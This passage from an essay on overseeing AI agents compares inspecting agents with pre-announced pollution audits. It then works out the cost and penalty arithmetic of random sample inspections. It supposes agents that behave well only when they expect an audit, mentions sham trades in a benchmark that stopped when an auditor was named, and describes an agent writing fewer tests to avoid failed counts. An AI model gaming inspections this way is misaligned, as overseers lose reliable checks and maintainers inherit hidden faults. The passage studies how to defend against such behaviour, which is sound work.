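Inspections can also be gamed. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run their filters on the day of the visit. An AI agent may likewise behave well only when it expects an inspection, which could be why the sentence about an external auditor stopped the sham trades in CoffeeBench. Choosing the sample after the agent has finished a large batch of work is safer, because the agent can't tell which tasks will be inspected. Inspectors should also vary what they look for. If they always count failed tests,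 the agent has a reason to write fewer tests, leaving the maintainers to find the faults.

Inspection takes time that could itself become an external cost. In the open-source example, replacing plan B with plan A saves 25 in total. If a careful inspection costs 50, inspecting every change isn't worthwhile. Inspecting one in five costs an average of 10 per change and leaves a gain of 15, but only if the sender stops using plan B. Since plan B saves the sender 30, the penalty for each case the inspectors catch has to exceed 150. A sender with less than that to lose would have to leave a deposit or buy insurance before the project accepted its work.
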